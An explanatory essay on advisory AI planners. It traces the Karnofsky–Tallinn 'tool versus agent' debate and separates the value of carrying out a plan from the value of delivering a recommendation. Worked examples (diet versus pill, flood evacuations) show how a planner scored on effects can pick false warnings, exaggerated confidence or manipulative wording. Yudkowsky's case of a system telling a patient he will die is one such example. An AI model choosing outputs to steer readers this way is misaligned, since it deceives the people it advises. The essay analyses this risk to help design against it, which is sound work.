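# Predicting what a recommended plan would do versus choosing a recommendation for its effects

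## Planning systems that recommend instead of act

An AI planning system takes a goal and makes a plan for reaching it. Some of these systems then carry out the plan, as a warehouse robot does once it has chosen a path between the shelves. Others, such as a route planner on a phone, only recommend the plan to people, who may follow it, change it or ignore it.

An advisory system has to rank the advice it could give. It can rank plans by what would happen if people carried them out, or it can rank the messages containing those plans by what will happen once people read them. The two rankings often agree, but when they don't, the message with the best effects may be one that misleads its readers. One question in AI safety is whether designers can build a powerful planner that ranks plans only by what carrying them out would do. The question grew out of an argument in 2011 and 2012 about whether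 software that only makes suggestions is safe.

A plan is a described course of action that people or machines could carry out. Delivery happens when the system's output reaches its readers, whether or not anyone acts on the plan in it.

### The parts of a planner

Suppose a driver wants to get to an airport soon. The candidate plans are the routes on the map, or as many of them as the software has time to generate. A model predicts how long each would take, for example 35 minutes by the motorway, 42 by the ring road and 50 through the centre. A scoring rule turns each prediction into a number. Here a shorter time gets a better score, though a driver who dislikes tolls would want a different rule. The software then picks the route with the best score, which is the motorway.

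A planning system that recommends instead of acting relies mainly on two components, a predictor and a planner. The predictor estimates the probability of an outcome under stated conditions but does no ranking. The planner searches for candidate plans, runs the predictor on each and ranks the results with a scoring rule. A faulty predictor produces wrong forecasts. Even when the forecasts are correct, a faulty scoring rule can lead the planner to rank first a plan whose outcome nobody wanted.

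### Karnofsky's pseudocode

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell phoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. They talked about the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small research charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software at least as capable as people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Tallinn supported the institute, while Karnofsky doubted the value of its work. They continued by email until late June and published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

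Karnofsky's idea on the telephone was that a computer able to calculate what the world would look like after various possible actions could report those results and do nothing else. Three days later he wrote it as a program of two lines, which computes a prediction from some data and a "hypothetical action" and prints it. By 15 May he had a comparison with Google Maps. The user states a goal, the software returns instructions along with a display of what following them would lead to, and the user can add constraints and ask again. The software never drives the car. On 18 May he wrote out what he called the "Google Maps AGI" in pseudocode, a sketch in the style of a programming language that no computer has to run:

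- `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());` The program turns the user's request into a scoring rule, or utility function, that assigns a number to every outcome. Karnofsky assumed it would understand what the speaker wants about as well as a person does.
- `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {` It then goes through a fixed list of actions one at a time.
- `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);` For each action the predictor computes an outcome from a fixed body of data, larger than any person could take in. Karnofsky imagined a human-quality method of prediction running on much better hardware, and he thought this the only function that had to go beyond what people and computers of the day could do.
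- `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome);` The scoring rule gives the predicted outcome its number.
- `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` When the number beats the best so far, the program stores the new number and the action that earned it.
- `report($leading_action);` After the last action on the list, the program displays the winner. It breaks the action into its component parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

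A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, compared this design, a "tool", with an "agent". Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the intermediate outcomes A would probably cause and the other actions that scored well. The agent's second step is "Execute Action A." In the pseudocode, the only change needed to turn the tool into an agent is to replace `report` with `execute` in the last line.

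Karnofsky found this reassuring. If programmers can separate a calculation from the step that uses its result, they can choose what that step does, and he believed that nearly all modern software allows this. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores. He also saw no reason to expect the display to be deceptive, since neither step of the tool is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. Google Maps, for example, has no goal that misleading a driver would serve.

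Tallinn drew the opposite lesson from the small difference between the two designs. In the 2011 emails he pointed out that someone could attach a trivial "master" program to the predictor that repeatedly queries it for the best next step towards a measurable goal and then takes that step. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the predictor for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such an extension was "probably though not definitely" easy. He had never claimed that his design was safe in bad hands, and he called it enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted.

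### Oracle, tool and agent

Writers on the subject already called a machine that only answers questions an "oracle". LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum where much of this debate took place, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. Tallinn passed on Bostrom's classification in the emails: oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Even an oracle therefore acts in the world when it answers, and its answers have consequences.

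Karnofsky insisted that a tool was different from an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either an agent that its makers had locked in a box or a system with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully, whereas his tool had no goal of its own. Whether that was fair to the literature is debatable, but the two words do refer to different properties. "Oracle" describes what a system can do, which is answer questions. "Tool", as Karnofsky used it, also describes how the system produces its output, which is by scoring options and showing the scores. A phone's route planner is both. A machine that can only print text, and that selects the text for its effect on the reader, is an oracle but not a tool.

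### What the exchange settled

Tallinn said that in Karnofsky's program he was "definitely concerned" about `prediction_function`. His concern in Karnofsky and Tallinn is mostly about the calculation itself. Suppose someone asks the machine a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The machine may know physics better than its makers do, so what guarantees that it will not seize resources to finish the computation? By June he called the function "a rug" under which Karnofsky had swept every difficulty, because a predictor good enough for an AGI would have to contain most of an AGI. Karnofsky answered that he saw only a formula by which the computer calculates a prediction from digital representations of the action and the data. He added that people also estimate the consequences of an act without performing it.

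That is a fair reply to the worry about side effects of computing, but it doesn't specify what is being predicted, and neither man asked. They came closest on 24 June, when Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position and included "giving manipulative answers" in a list of side effects that the design would have to be free of. In Karnofsky's whole scenario, the first AGI is such an adviser, has no side effects and is never used to build another type of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of this below 10% and probably below 1%. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough for their purposes. In the last three emails, all sent the same day, the two men mostly discussed what kind of disagreement they had and agreed to publish the exchange.

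The 2012 post drew formal answers. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, had read a draft and granted that the institute had not written a clear response to the argument about tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied that a planning oracle has hidden dangers and would need much the same safety work as an agent.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, also objected that agents will displace tools in the market because customers want results and regard advice as a poor substitute. Human review also slows a system down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepted this argument for missile guidance and financial trading. But he expected senior people to keep strategic decisions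 for themselves, because the stakes are high, there is time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

In the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern's forecast was winning. By late 2026, the same language models both write plans and execute them. Plan-only use is a setting in the software around the model, or a decision by the company that sells the product. In a coding assistant, for example, Karnofsky's last line has become an option that the user can change from one task to the next. The assistant may list its proposed changes and wait for approval, but with the setting off, it makes them.

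### Supposing that something is brought about

To state exactly what a predictor predicts, we must distinguish between finding that something is so and making it so. In the case of a barometer, air pressure both moves the needle and brings the weather. Suppose that 10 out of 100 days are stormy, and that the needle points to "storm" on 9 of those 10 days and on 1 of the 90 calm days. Someone who sees the needle pointing to "storm" should then expect a storm with probability 9 in 10. But if a child opens the case and pushes the needle to "storm", the probability of a storm stays at 1 in 10, because the needle's position no longer depends on the air pressure.

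The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this. In the example, P(storm | needle at "storm"), the probability of a storm given that one observes the reading, is 0.9. P(storm | do(needle at "storm")), the probability of a storm given that something from outside puts the needle there, is 0.1. The operator do(X) stands for an intervention, in which one supposes that X comes about from outside and infers nothing about its usual causes. In an example from the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, the intervention fixes a person's obesity at some value independently of diet or exercise and leaves everything else intact, "especially the processes that respond to X".

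A barometer can also affect the world through the people who read it. The intervention do(needle at "storm") doesn't cause a storm, but sailors who see the forced needle may stay in harbour, which may well leave the bay empty of boats. A correct prediction under the intervention has to include this effect.

### The event that the pseudocode leaves open

`$action` has two meanings in Karnofsky's program. In the prediction line it stands for something that happens in the world, and in the last line for something that appears on a screen. This makes no difference for an agent, which predicts what will follow from executing A and then executes A. A tool executes nothing, so its prediction could be conditional on do(people carry out the plan) or on do(the report reaches its readers), and the code doesn't specify which.

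Suppose a town council asks such a system how to save water in a drought, and one candidate plan is a month-long ban on watering gardens. If the town carries out the ban, water use might fall by 20%. But if the system recommends the ban, a newspaper may print the report, residents may soak their lawns before any ban begins, and the council may then vote the plan down, so that water use rises by 5%. Both forecasts can be correct. A planner that uses the forecast for carrying out the ban will rate it highly, while one that uses the forecast for recommending it will look for a different report.

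Karnofsky plainly meant a system that predicts what a recommended plan would do, not one that chooses a recommendation for its effects. He wrote to Tallinn of the outcomes "of your following those instructions", and his two-line program called the action hypothetical. But a variable's name does not constrain what a function computes, and which of the two the system does matters for his claim that the display would have no reason to deceive. Drexler says more generally that optimising for results favours manipulating the client's decisions, while optimising for results conditional on actions need not involve it.

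Even Google Maps is a less clear case than it seems because, as Gwern observes, countless drivers act on its directions and change traffic patterns. The software can ignore the effect of recommending a 35-minute motorway route to a single driver, but if it shows that route to everyone at once, the motorway jams. A service that chose what to display based on the effect on total traffic would have to spread drivers across several roads, and on some mornings it might do best by telling some users that a slower route was the fastest.

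## The value of a plan if carried out and the value of delivering it

Each of the two readings of Karnofsky's `$action` produces its own score. Let U be the number that the scoring rule assigns to an outcome, and let E[U | X] be the expected score given X, which is the average of U over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The execution value of a plan p is the expected score if people or machines carry it out:

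E[U | do(plan p is carried out)]

The delivery value of an output p is the expected score if the output reaches its readers, whatever they then do:

E[U | do(output p is delivered)]

"Execution value" and "delivery value" are not standard terms, though medical statistics and operations research have close equivalents. In the second formula, p stands for the whole output, including its wording. Two reports that recommend the same plan in different words therefore have the same execution value but may have different delivery values.

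As with the barometer, do(output p is delivered) counts only what delivery causes. If a system prints an evacuation plan only when it detects smoke, the value of delivering the plan includes people walking to the exits but not the fire that the printout would normally indicate. The first formula likewise leaves out what a decision to carry out the plan would indicate about the people who made that decision. It is somewhat ambiguous, though, because it doesn't specify whether the people who carry out the plan have read the system's report.

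### A diet and a pill

Suppose that 20% of patients with some disease recover without treatment. Plan A is a strict diet, and 80% of patients would recover if they followed it. Plan B is a daily pill, and 60% would recover if they took it. If the score U is 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, the expected score is the probability of recovery, so the diet has an execution value of 0.80 and the pill 0.60. A planner that ranks plans by execution value recommends the diet.

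Diets are hard to keep to, however. Say that 25% of patients follow the diet when the software recommends it, while 90% take the pill when it recommends that. To keep the sums simple, assume that everyone else does nothing, that the patients who follow a plan are no different from those who don't, and that reading the recommendation has no effect on health. The delivery values are then:

- Diet: 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35
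- Pill: 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.56

A planner that ranks outputs by delivery value recommends the pill. This seems like good advice, and many doctors would give it, because patients can benefit more from a treatment they take than from a better one they abandon.

But the software could write a third text that recommends the diet and falsely warns that patients who don't follow it will die early. If the warning frightens 85% of patients into following the diet, the delivery value is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71.

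| Output | Patients who follow it | Execution value of the plan | Delivery value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet, described truthfully | 25% | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Pill, described truthfully | 90% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Diet, with a false warning | 85% | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The pill has the highest delivery value of the honest outputs, but the lie has the highest of all three. Both results come from the same calculation, since patients will take the pill and the false warning will frighten them into dieting. The lie has no advantage in execution value, because a false warning doesn't change what the diet does for someone who follows it.

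A designer might try to fix the scoring rule by subtracting a penalty for each patient who receives a false warning. The penalty would have to exceed 0.15, because the false warning scores that much higher than the pill, and a more effective lie would require a larger penalty. Banning false statements would also remove the warning, but it would still allow selective use of true ones. A text containing only true stories about successful dieters would outscore the pill if it persuaded more than 60% of patients to follow the diet.

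Ranking by execution value can also lead to worse outcomes. If a clinic simply passes on the software's recommendation of the diet, 35% of its patients recover, whereas 56% would have recovered with the pill. How to define effects of this kind is a separate question from whether, and at what point, a designer should let them count.

### What readers may do

The sums for the diet and the pill are a special case of a general expansion. Write r for what the readers do once they have the output. Then:

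E[U | do(output p is delivered)] = Σ P(r | do(output p is delivered)) × E[U | do(output p is delivered), r]

The sum runs over all possible responses r. The example includes only two, following the plan and ignoring it, but readers can also misread the plan, follow part of it, or react to the text itself.

Control engineers use a similar formula. In *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), a driver-assistance system recommends an acceleration r, and the driver chooses an actual acceleration a with probability P(a | r, x), where x is the traffic situation. The cost function depends on a and x but not on r. The model covers drivers who follow the recommendation, ignore it or do something in between, but it can't represent a driver whom the recommendation itself distracts.

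People often ignore software's recommendations. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. Ignoring a recommendation can also be right. The paper mentions warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba who packed some orders in smaller boxes than the software recommended, because the software didn't account for goods that fold. When readers know something the planner doesn't, delivery value can be higher than execution value.

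People also commonly follow advice only in part. In the pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), about 28 to 40% of the difference between two AI recommendations showed up in participants' final portfolios, but only for some features of a portfolio. Differences in how concentrated the recommended investments were had no detectable effect. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians who received AI advice sometimes moved to a plan adjacent to the one the AI had mentioned.

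A text can also have effects even if nobody carries out the plan in it. The residents who soak their lawns after reading about a possible watering ban are reacting to the news, and the council never adopts the ban. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models a health app whose daily recommendations can tire patients and make them less likely to follow later ones. If the app recommends a walk today, part of the message's delivery value is its effect on whether the patient follows the app's recommendations next week.

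The two values can also differ in the term for readers who follow the plan, because these readers have selected themselves. Suppose a quarter of the patients are determined, and 95% of them would recover on the diet, compared with 75% of the others. The execution value is still 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.80, but if only the determined patients follow the recommendation, 95% of the followers recover. In the expansion, we observe which readers follow the plan after delivery, whereas the execution value is calculated for an intervention that makes everyone follow it.

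The two values are equal when everyone follows the plan exactly and the text has no other effect. The sum then has a single term, the execution value. The two values can also be equal by chance, when one effect cancels another.

The two rankings also agree if the same share of patients follows whichever plan the software recommends and the rest do nothing. If half follow, the diet's delivery value is 0.50 and the pill's is 0.40. In the original example, the order reverses because patients find the diet much harder to follow than the pill.

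### Offering a treatment and taking it

Medical statisticians make the same distinction when they analyse clinical trials. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, but some stop the treatment early or never start it. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned, whether or not patients adhered. *Strengthening causal inference from randomised controlled trials of complex interventions* explains that this is the effect of offering an intervention, not of taking part in it. The per-protocol effect is the effect the trial would have found if every patient had adhered to its protocol.

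Delivery value corresponds to the intention-to-treat effect and execution value to the per-protocol effect. If a trial compared recommending the diet, recommending the pill and recommending nothing, the intention-to-treat effects would be 0.15 for the diet and 0.36 for the pill, which are the delivery values minus the 0.20 who recover anyway. The per-protocol effects would be 0.60 and 0.40. Like the two values, the two effects are equal when everyone adheres completely, as in a single-dose vaccine trial at a controlled facility, according to *Designing target trials using electronic health records*. Complete adherence is not assured when people have to take a medicine daily for three months.

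The per-protocol effect is harder to estimate, because no trial observes what would have happened to the people who didn't adhere if they had. In *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*, Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026) warn that analysing only the patients who completed their treatment without major deviations is biased, and that people easily confuse this analysis with the per-protocol effect. A researcher who used it would report the 95% recovery rate of the determined dieters as if it were the diet's execution value.

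They also give a real case in which the two questions differ. The PIONEER-1 trial compared the diabetes drug semaglutide with a placebo. Patients whose blood sugar stayed high could receive other drugs, and 19.7% of the placebo group did, compared with 4.0% to 9.1% of the semaglutide groups, depending on the dose. Comparing the groups as assigned therefore shows the effect of semaglutide, sometimes followed by other drugs, relative to a placebo more often followed by other drugs. Finding out what semaglutide does by itself requires estimating what would have happened if nobody had taken the extra drugs.

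Statisticians disagree about how useful such hypothetical questions are. Andrea Troxel and colleagues argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that the main text of a trial report should contain only intention-to-treat results, partly because a hypothetical scenario "didn't occur in reality". Keene and colleagues replied that a counterfactual scenario can still be relevant, and that journals should report both kinds of result when both answer important clinical questions.

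Whether to use execution value depends on who is asking. One could raise Troxel's objection against it, since a planner that uses it may recommend a diet based on every patient following it, which will not happen. But a patient deciding whether to start the diet needs the 0.80, because the 0.35 mostly reflects other people's failure to follow it. A health service that can print only one leaflet for everybody has good reason to look at the 0.35 and the 0.56. This is also why the European consensus in *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments* makes intention-to-treat the primary analysis for trials that study treatments in ordinary practice.

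The analogy is limited because researchers decide what to tell patients before a trial begins and then measure the effect. They don't search through thousands of possible leaflets for the one with the largest intention-to-treat effect. A planner that ranks outputs by delivery value does search this way, and it can find outputs like the false warning.

### Recommendations for people who follow them only sometimes

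Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask how software should adjust its recommendations when people follow them only part of the time. In their model, a decision-maker such as a doctor already has a baseline policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, and the software recommends a different one. The adherence level θ is a number between 0 and 1. What the doctor ends up doing is the effective policy:

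effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

The doctor ignores the software when θ = 0 and always follows it when θ = 1. The software should recommend whatever makes the effective policy perform best. This means choosing a recommendation by its delivery value, assuming that readers either follow it or carry on as before. The model doesn't depend on why doctors deviate. The same recommendation is optimal whether they follow at random with an average adherence of θ or deviate in the most harmful way possible with an adherence of at least θ.

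Recommending a policy on the assumption that doctors will always follow it can produce worse results than the baseline, as a small example shows. The recommended policy starts patients on a new treatment that the doctor has never prescribed, and the doctor's usual follow-up harms patients who are on it. With one choice of numbers, the baseline policy earns a return of 0.50 and the recommended policy, if fully followed, earns 0.55. If the doctor follows the recommendations half of the time, the return drops to 0.275. Half of the patients start the new treatment, half of those then get the wrong follow-up, and the harm to them outweighs the small gain for the others who start it.

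The effective policy is a mixture of two policies, but its return here is far below that of either one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, recommending the policy that would be best under full adherence can leave people worse off than their old habits by an arbitrarily large amount.

A recommendation that takes θ into account avoids this. It never does worse than the baseline, since the software can always recommend what people already do, and its return never falls as adherence rises. When θ is close enough to 1, the policy that is best under full adherence is also the best one to recommend. In a machine-repair simulation, this was true for θ of 0.88 or more. At lower levels, ignoring partial adherence reduced the return by up to 13.34% of what was achievable. In a simulated drug-dosing problem, the loss reached 6.52% if doctors' usual practice was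 always to give a low dose, but it was close to zero if they always gave a high one.

These losses arise only when earlier decisions affect later ones. When patients arrive independently and each needs a single decision, a uniform adherence rate θ changes the result but not the best recommendation. For example, the diet remains better than the pill if half of the patients follow either recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also extend their model to adherence that varies with the action, as it does between the diet and the pill, because people probably accept a recommendation more readily when it is close to what they already do.

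The title *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* could also describe a planner that recommends the diet with a false warning, which raises adherence from 25% to 85%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model cannot produce such a planner because it takes adherence, θ, as given, and they say they aim to fit the recommendation to θ rather than raise it. They mention that θ could depend on the recommended policy, but they expect this to make the multi-stage problems too hard to solve. Choosing by delivery value is much safer when the software only picks from a list of treatments than when it also writes the text that presents them.

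### Predicting an effect and choosing for it

A planner can maximise delivery value, but a system can also calculate it without using it to choose a recommendation. For example, software could show a doctor that the diet would cure 80% of patients if they followed it, and that about 35% would recover if she merely recommended it. She might then prescribe the pill, or arrange cooking classes to help more patients keep to the diet.

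Steering means choosing an output because of the effect its delivery will have on readers or the world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base an AI design on the difference between prediction and steering. Their predictor is supposed to forecast everything that matters, including lies that people tell and the effects of its own answers, while no part of it prefers one effect to another. They write the release of an answer as an intervention, do(deployed answer = q), and require the predictor to estimate what would happen under it. Supposing that q is released may change the predictor's estimates of the future but never of the past, for the same reason that pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the air pressure. The definition is coherent, though whether training can produce such a predictor is a separate question. For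 example, a weather service can predict that a storm warning will empty the beaches and still issue warnings only when it expects storms.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment in which prediction and steering are separate steps. Participants answered questions with two options, such as which of two art periods a painting came from. They then saw advice with a confidence level and could revise their answers. The researchers made the advice by averaging earlier participants' answers instead of using a real AI. The advice was right about 80% of the time, and its confidence was roughly calibrated, so advice given with 70% confidence was right about 70% of the time. People changed their answers only about half the time.

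In the first step, which involved only prediction, the researchers trained a model on these responses to estimate how people would react to a given piece of advice. They then used the model to search for the change to the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. The altered advice pointed to the same answer but was shown with more confidence than was warranted, and people did better with it, in simulations and in tests with new participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the altered advice can mislead users, and they don't propose the method for practical use.

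This result is hard to call sinister, since the participants got more answers right. But a planner scored on people's final answers would have chosen the exaggeration without being told to. The false warning about the diet raises recoveries in the same way, by making readers more certain than the facts allow.

Steering doesn't require a false statement of fact either. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who anticipates how a client will combine his recommendation with one from her own AI. Suppose she always averages the two. If he thinks she should put 10% of her savings into bonds and expects her AI to suggest 6%, he can get her to 10% by recommending 14%. The 14% recommendation is wrong when judged by its execution value, because he doesn't want her to follow it.

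### A system with only a monitor

The definitions should also give a clear answer for a system that can only display things on a monitor. Such a system could still choose what to display according to what happens afterwards, even though it looks like the ideal adviser because it has no robot arm or internet connection.

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is a good test case because its definition is exact. At each step it receives an input, which includes a reward, and produces the output that it expects to lead to the most reward in the long run. *Can you be a bit more specific in your interpretation of AIXI*, a forum comment from the debate over Karnofsky's proposal, describes how AIXI takes its previous output into account and so comes to model first the correlation and eventually the causal connection between its outputs and its inputs.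 If the output is connected to a monitor, the outputs are pictures, and AIXI learns in the same way what each picture leads to. It ranks the pictures by delivery value, with reward as U, so the highest-ranked picture needn't contain a plan.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, made much the same point about planning systems in general. If the scoring rule rates only the end result, he wrote, the system might say something false because acting on it leads to a result that counts as good. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system tells him that he will certainly die of it soon. He ends his life in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The example also shows how much damage a careless scoring rule can do when the system can choose any text that satisfies it.

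Neither a monitor nor a run of honest answers is therefore evidence that a system ranks plans by execution value. Suppose the diet software moves to a clinic where 90% of patients follow the diet after reading a truthful description of it. The truthful recommendation then has a delivery value of 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74. If 85% still follow the diet after reading the false warning, the warning's delivery value stays at 0.71, so software that ranks by delivery value would give the truthful recommendation. Software that ranks by execution value would give the same one, and an inspector who tested only at this clinic could not tell the two apart. To do that, the inspector has to change the readers, keep the treatments the same, and check whether the output changes.

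Some systems would pass this test for the plan and fail it for the wording. Yudkowsky pointed out that the `report` step in Karnofsky's program is far from trivial, because a chess computer's full reason for a move is a search tree with billions of branches, and some procedure has to decide what to show. In his formal version of that step, the system predicts how accurate the user's beliefs will be after each possible explanation and selects an explanation on this basis. The aim is admirable, but the system is still choosing the explanation for its effect on the reader. It could select an exaggeration if that left readers with more accurate beliefs overall, much as exaggerated confidence did for Vodrahalli's participants.

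*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, another contribution to that debate, predicts that tools will keep the two apart by using one process to optimise the answer and another to optimise its presentation. That helps only if the second process isn't scored on results. Software could pick the diet purely for its execution value of 0.80, then choose the wording that leads to the most recoveries, and so produce the false warning. Printing the diet and the predicted recovery rates in a fixed format would remove the choice of wording.

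## What "if the plan were carried out" can mean

To calculate an execution value, a predictor has to suppose that people carry out a plan, and it can do this in more than one way. A commenter raised the problem in 2012 in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong thread that Paul Crowley had opened to discuss the argument about tools. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky's `prediction_function` might suppose an intervention that makes people carry out the action, or one that makes the program's own calculation produce that action as its output. It might also infer the state of the world from the fact that people eventually took the action. The commenter doubted that building a tool instead of an agent would remove these problems.

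Written as formulas, the possibilities are:

- E[U | do(plan p is carried out)]. Something from outside makes people carry out the plan. This is the execution value.
- E[U | do(this computation outputs p)]. Something makes the system output the plan, and readers respond however they would. This is usually the same as the delivery value.
- E[U | plan p is carried out]. Nothing intervenes. The predictor learns, as if from a news report, that people carried out the plan, and infers what else is probably true. This is the conditional forecast.

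The output of a computation can differ from a single delivery because one computation may run in many places. If ten thousand drivers use the same software and make the same request, supposing that the computation outputs the motorway route means supposing that all ten thousand see it. There is no such difference for a single report to a town council.

### Evacuations that look deadly

Suppose a river town has had 100 floods, 20 severe and 80 mild. The town's engineer watches the river, and on her advice the council evacuated the town before 16 of the severe floods and 4 of the mild ones. In a severe flood, 50 people die if the town stays and 17 die if it evacuates. Two of those 17 die because of the evacuation itself, in car crashes or while being moved out of hospital. A mild flood kills nobody, but evacuating before one still kills two people.

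| | Severe floods | Mild floods | Average deaths per flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town evacuated | 16, with 17 deaths each | 4, with 2 deaths each | 14 |
| Town stayed | 4, with 50 deaths each | 76, with no deaths | 2.5 |

Another flood is now on its way, and the planning software doesn't know how bad it will be. The conditional forecast is 14 deaths if the town evacuates and 2.5 if it stays, so a planner that ranks plans by conditional forecast will recommend staying. The execution values, counted in deaths, are:

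- Evacuate: 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 2 = 5
- Stay: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10

Evacuating halves the expected deaths. It looks deadly in the records because the town mostly evacuates when the river is already dangerous.

Someone in another country who hears on the radio that the town has evacuated should expect about 14 deaths, as the software forecasts. But if the council takes the software's advice and stays for every flood, staying will lead to 10 deaths on average instead of 2.5, because the town will now also stay for the severe floods that it used to flee. A more accurate predictor doesn't help by itself, since 14 is already the correct conditional forecast.

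If the software also receives the river level, and the engineer relied on nothing else, it can compare leaving with staying in floods of the same severity. It then forecasts 17 deaths for leaving and 50 for staying in a severe flood, and 2 and 0 in a mild one. It can also recommend leaving only when the river is high, which lowers the average to 3.4 deaths. But this works only if the software has everything that influenced the council. If the engineer also reacted to unrecorded cracks in the flood wall, the decision to evacuate is still evidence of greater danger, and the software again forecasts too many deaths for evacuating.

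### Evidential and causal conditionals

Philosophers call this the difference between evidential and causal decision theory. A person following evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act, while someone following causal decision theory considers only what the act would cause. People who see a therapist are more anxious on average than people who don't, but seeing a therapist doesn't make them anxious, so a causal theorist doesn't count the correlation as a reason to avoid therapy.

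Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, build their causal theory on sentences of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen". The blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories* gives their formula for the value of an act A:

CEU(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × U(A & S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, and A □→ S means "if A were done, S would be the case". In the town's case the states are a severe flood and a mild one. Evacuating doesn't affect the river, so the probability that the flood would be severe if the town evacuated is the same as the probability that it will be severe, 0.2. The evidential calculation instead uses the probability of a severe flood given an evacuation, 0.8, and this accounts for the whole difference between 5 deaths and 14.

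David Lewis's version of causal decision theory gives the same result by a different method. He lists the hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the act. On one, which has probability 0.2, 17 people die if the town leaves and 50 die if it stays. On the other, which has probability 0.8, 2 die if it leaves and none die if it stays. Supposing that one performs the act does not change these probabilities, so the planner uses the same ones for every plan. Other versions use the chances that outcomes would have if the agent performed the act, a formulation that *Letters from Long Ago* examines. These versions suit a flood in which nothing settles beforehand whether 15 or 19 people would die.

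The English word "if" doesn't settle which calculation a speaker wants. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man known to be obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. He got up at eight, and he says that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten instead of midnight. His claim easily sounds true, even though getting up can't affect the previous evening. Philosophers call it a backtracking conditional, because the speaker reasons back from an event to what must have led to it. A resident who knows the council well might similarly say, "If they evacuated us tonight, the river would be about to burst its banks." Using that sentence in the formula brings back the 0.8. *Two-boxing is irrational* grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate how their conditional works. A designer whose software takes requests in plain English has to stipulate something similar.

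A defender of evidential theory can reply that the engineer already knows what the river looks like, so her decision gives her no further evidence about it. Once she takes her evidence into account, the two theories agree. This defence is reasonable for someone choosing her own act. It is much less useful for an adviser like the software, which predicts what follows when other people act, because those people may act on information it doesn't have.

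### Forecasts about actions that nobody takes

Economists and computer scientists encountered conditional forecasts when they tried to make decisions with prediction markets, in which experts earn money by improving a shared forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a decision market, with a separate market for each possible action. As Chen, Kash and colleagues describe in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, experts forecast what will happen under each action, the decision-maker compares the forecasts and picks an action, and the markets for the other actions become void.

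An expert's forecast for an action is voided unless the decision-maker takes that action. If the council keeps listening to its engineer, an expert in the market for deaths after an evacuation gets paid only when there is an evacuation, which is mostly when the river is high, so she should forecast 14 deaths, not 5. A council that took the market price as the effect of evacuating would make the same mistake as the planner.

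Chen and colleagues study a different consequence of voiding, that experts may gain by lying. In their example, a project manager is choosing between two developers, A and B. The markets put A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and B's at 80%. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If she honestly raises A's figure to 70%, the manager hires B, A's market becomes void and she earns nothing. But if she also pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and pays her for improving A's forecast. Her false forecast about B costs her nothing, because nobody will find out how B would have done.

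The expert cares which developer gets the job only because one of the two choices pays her. Othman and Sandholm, whose result Chen and colleagues extend, studied decision-makers who always take whichever action looks best. A suitable payment can get a single expert to reveal honestly which action that is, but with several experts in a market, no payment rule makes an honest forecast the best one for each of them.

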